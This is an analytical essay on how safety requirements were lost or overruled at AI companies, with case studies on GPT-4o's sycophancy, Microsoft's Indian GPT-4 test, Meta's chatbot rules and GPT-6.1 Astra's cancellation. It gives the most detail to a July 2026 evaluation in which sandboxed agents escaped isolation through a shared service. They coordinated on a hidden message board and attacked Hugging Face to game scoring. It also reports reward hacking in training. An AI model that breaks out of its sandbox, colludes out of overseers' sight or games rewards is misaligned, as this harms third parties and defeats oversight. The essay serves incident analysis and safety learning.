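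Business customers face a similar problem. The maker of the hospital assistant can learn from a system card how a model did in OpenAI's tests, but not which assumptions about patients and night staff it has to check for itself. OpenAI's documented reasons for accepting a risk, along with the conditions that would undermine those reasons, could be a useful starting point. To help the hospital, the relevant conditions would have to reach the maker and then the hospital's buyer, in words each could act on.

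## Incidents at AI companies

Company documents describe how a safety requirement should reach a release, and an incident can show whether it did. To tell whether a requirement was lost or overruled, we need to know who had heard of it and what information the decision-makers had. At AI companies, most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves or from people who have fallen out with them.

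### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The requirement existed in writing, since OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk for some time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had several ways to check a new version before launch:

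| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
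| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against the testers' unease, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call". OpenAI used "we" throughout its account and did not name the person or committee who decided.

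The written requirement in the Model Spec did not make it into the launch tests. This counts as a handoff loss because OpenAI has confirmed that the rule existed and that no launch test covered it. The testers' concern did reach the people who decided to launch, but in a weak form, and they overruled it. No tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. If a tester had written that the model was agreeing with users who were wrong, which the Model Spec discourages, the decision-makers might still have launched, but they would have had to overrule company policy and not just a feeling.

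The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the candid answer wins:

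Candid: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

Flattering: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

If the ratings make up half the total, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the main signal's scores for both answers haven't changed. The flattering answer takes the lead when the ratings make up about 43%. If their share starts at 10% and each change adds 12 percentage points, the candid answer still wins after two changes but loses after the third. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

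OpenAI also realised that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Flattery does much more damage to someone in a mental health crisis than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The launch tests therefore probably relied on an outdated domain assumption about what people used ChatGPT for.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence consisted of testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

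### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so a safety requirement may have to pass from one company to the other. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board for this purpose, with processes dating from 2021. The board was to review any model that crossed agreed capability thresholds, either before its first release or before downstream deployment. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

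The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that GPT-4 had reached the public without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft proceeded without clearance. The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI board member, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

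Earlier reporting supports parts of this account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Microsoft's Bing chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023 for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test or what it might have learned from it. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly because inaccurate and strange answers might take time to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

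Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi made a general argument for testing in public when he told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). This supports learning from users, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip a review before users first encounter the model.

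Microsoft's 2023 statement and the New Yorker's report could both be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider launch. Microsoft may also have thought that a limited test did not count as a release. In that case, the companies disagreed about what "release" meant, and a definition might have helped. But if OpenAI did advise against this test, Microsoft knew of the objection and overruled it. The date and minutes of the board's review would largely settle the matter.

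OpenAI's directors may not have known about the test, which features in the dispute over why they removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Windows Central relays an allegation that Altman was present but did not share the news, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the claims. If the allegation is true, management had information that it did not pass to the board, which would be a handoff loss whether Altman forgot or deliberately kept quiet. According to Tech Brew, an independent investigation into the complaints behind Altman's removal ended without a written report, so there is no official finding to check either account against.

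### Meta's approved rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The document allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had nevertheless approved it, according to Reuters' article in Global News.

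In this case the written rule itself was unsafe, so a contractor who received every page and followed it exactly would have trained the chatbot to behave harmfully. Better traceability, or asking the contractor to repeat the rule back, would have made that outcome more likely.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson Andy Stone called such content "inconsistent with our policies", The Decoder reports. If he is right, Meta had a sound general policy, and the safety requirement was lost before the approval, between the people responsible for the policy and the people who wrote detailed examples that contradicted it. Stone's statement is the only evidence for this, and Meta had an obvious interest in describing the passages as a mistake.

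It is harder to explain why so many approvals did not help. The reviewers may have read the passages and accepted them, perhaps because they were used to judging what people may post on Facebook. According to a summary of Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek was puzzled by some of what the rules allowed, and distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. Or they may have approved the document without reading every example, much as QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

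The reviewers' comments on earlier drafts would show whether they never read the passages or read and accepted them. If they never read them, Meta could ask each reviewer to sign for a few named pages. If they accepted them, Meta would need reviewers with different judgement or more freedom to object. Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, but changing one rule does not show that the review has improved.

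### OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

OpenAI uses sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to test what its models can do. In the cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026, the agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The isolation depended on an assumption about a service that many sandboxes shared. OpenAI let agents use the service to install software, but the agents found they could also use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to METR's findings, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to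 get past the evaluation's scoring.

Staff had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
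| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage of the shared service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff fixed known weaknesses and later rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs |

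OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. One team had seen the warning sign in May, but the people who had to act on it in July did not know about it. OpenAI has admitted both facts, which makes this the best-documented case here of information lost in a handoff.

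The decision of 27 June was different, because the on-call staff knew that agents were using the board to move through the network and chose to let the evaluation run. It is unclear from the public accounts whether they had also heard about the sightings in May. They may have had no rule for when to stop. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident. Jake Williams, one of the security specialists IANS consulted, argued more harshly that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the service and failed to add monitoring, which he called "nothing short of negligence".

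The July repair was also narrower than the original requirement. Rebuilding the service cleared the message board only as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. If staff had asked whether the agents were still isolated from each other, they would have had a reason to look for a replacement board.

Monitoring might have caught the incident. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It also ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. These protections already existed elsewhere in the company, but nobody had required them for this kind of test.

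Some of the agents recognised that they might be breaking the rules. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that its goal was to find the solution. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar shortcuts. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward. The reward depended more on finishing the task than on following the rules.

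The evaluation also gave the agents no good way to stop. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A person stuck on an impossible assignment might tell a manager. Evaluation designers could write a similar option into the specification and give credit for an honest report of failure.

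METR's findings can confirm only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they studied 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to Greenblatt (2026). The sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the response on 5 July all came earlier, so readers still depend on OpenAI for what its staff told each other.

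Legal action may eventually reveal more of those exchanges. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied its safety requirements when deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it cancelled the launch planned for October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope users had authorised and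 one on reporting its own actions.

One likely reason is that the bad news came from a measurement. With GPT-4o, the test results were good and the testers had only an impression that something was wrong. By September 2026, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour it was worried about. One of them used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 took similar tests, any such attempt would clearly have been a regression.

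Comparing the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was useful because Astra had scored well and OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model to date, which made a decline hard to explain away. A weaker predecessor might have set a low bar.

The cancelled launch may have other explanations. The Hugging Face incident was only two months old, and several states were asking questions. The people who ran the tests may also have had more authority than the GPT-4o testers. Because these factors may have acted together, we can't tell from one cancellation which mattered most. OpenAI's response to a similar result in a year without outside scrutiny would be more informative.

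The cancellation also doesn't test OpenAI's 2025 promise to block a launch on testers' impressions alone, even when user trials looked good, because GPT-6.1 had bad scores. The promise will be tested when a model has good scores and is close to launch, but an experienced tester has a bad impression of it.

Outsiders will rarely hear about a case in which a safety requirement held. If a company quietly delays a model for two weeks, there is no incident to report. The GPT-6.1 case became public because a senior employee talked to a newspaper. Lists of known incidents therefore probably leave out many requirements that held.

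### The author of the safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explaining the results of internal tests to outsiders. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

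*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one human mistake from causing a disaster.

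OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant, but only the last addresses his complaint about pace.

Robinson's main argument is about trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its protections. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage via TechCrunch.

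Trial and error worked fairly well for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI recognised the model's sycophancy within two days of completing the release, and the full rollback took about a day. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime, but the company could withdraw the model. OpenAI also argued in its account of the episode that tests can't predict every subtle problem and that real use helps staff find them. A slower launch would not have helped unless somebody had used the extra time to test for sycophancy.

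Robinson's argument is much stronger for the July evaluation. The agents had been finding ways round their restrictions since May, and by the time OpenAI connected their activity to Hugging Face, they had already broken into another company, which could not be undone. A second barrier that did not depend on the shared service would have been the kind of backup he has in mind.

Robinson's published remarks fit the explanation based on rewards, but they describe a general lack of care and do not identify a requirement that went missing. He could offer better evidence than most former employees because he handled both the internal findings and the published reports. A list of testers' warnings to him that later disappeared from a report would show exactly what was lost, though his duty of confidentiality may prevent him from publishing one.

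### What each kind of source leaves out

A company's post-mortem usually draws on the best records, but the company decides which questions to answer. OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A reader would have concluded that the training had gone wrong and that nobody had noticed before launch. On 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that testers had been uneasy and that it had decided to launch anyway. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, criticised the first account as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

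Both accounts may be accurate, but only the longer one shows that someone had overruled a concern. When a company has published only one short explanation of an incident, that explanation could also be accurate and still omit an overruled concern.

Companies are also more likely to admit a mistake once they have a remedy to announce. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face incident both end with a list of improvements. The admissions can still be true. Those that go against the company's interest, such as OpenAI's statement that its July responders did not grasp what another team had seen, deserve more trust than its assurance that the new safeguards are enough.

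News reports can change a meaning too. According to Axios, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes an almost identical sentence with "should" instead of "could". The report may contain both versions, or one of the outlets may have misquoted it. The difference might matter in a lawsuit, because with "should" OpenAI admits that staff ought to have responded earlier, rather than only that they could have.

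When documents leak, the person who leaked them chooses what becomes public, instead of the company. Meta's rules are strong evidence of what the company had approved, because Reuters obtained the text and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. The evidence for Microsoft's test in India is weaker because it rests partly on interviews. Some of the memos behind the New Yorker's investigation were written by people who had serious disagreements with Altman. They may still be right, and they may have been the only people with a reason to write things down.

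Leaks are easier to check when they include a number. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the risks of very advanced AI, but the New Yorker reports that the team received only 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. If that figure is wrong, OpenAI could show it by publishing its records of computer use, but it has no similar way to disprove the claim that its culture is broken.

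Former employees can speak more freely than those who stay. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Whatever happened in those cases, current staff have good reasons to be careful. The public therefore hears more from people who left unhappy than from colleagues who saw the same events and thought the company handled them well.

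METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and expects that a full one could take weeks or months. Under the proposal, according to The Decoder, investigators would ask what safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. To find a lost requirement, they would also need the messages, tickets and shift notes exchanged between the company's teams, including those from the weeks before anyone called the event an incident.
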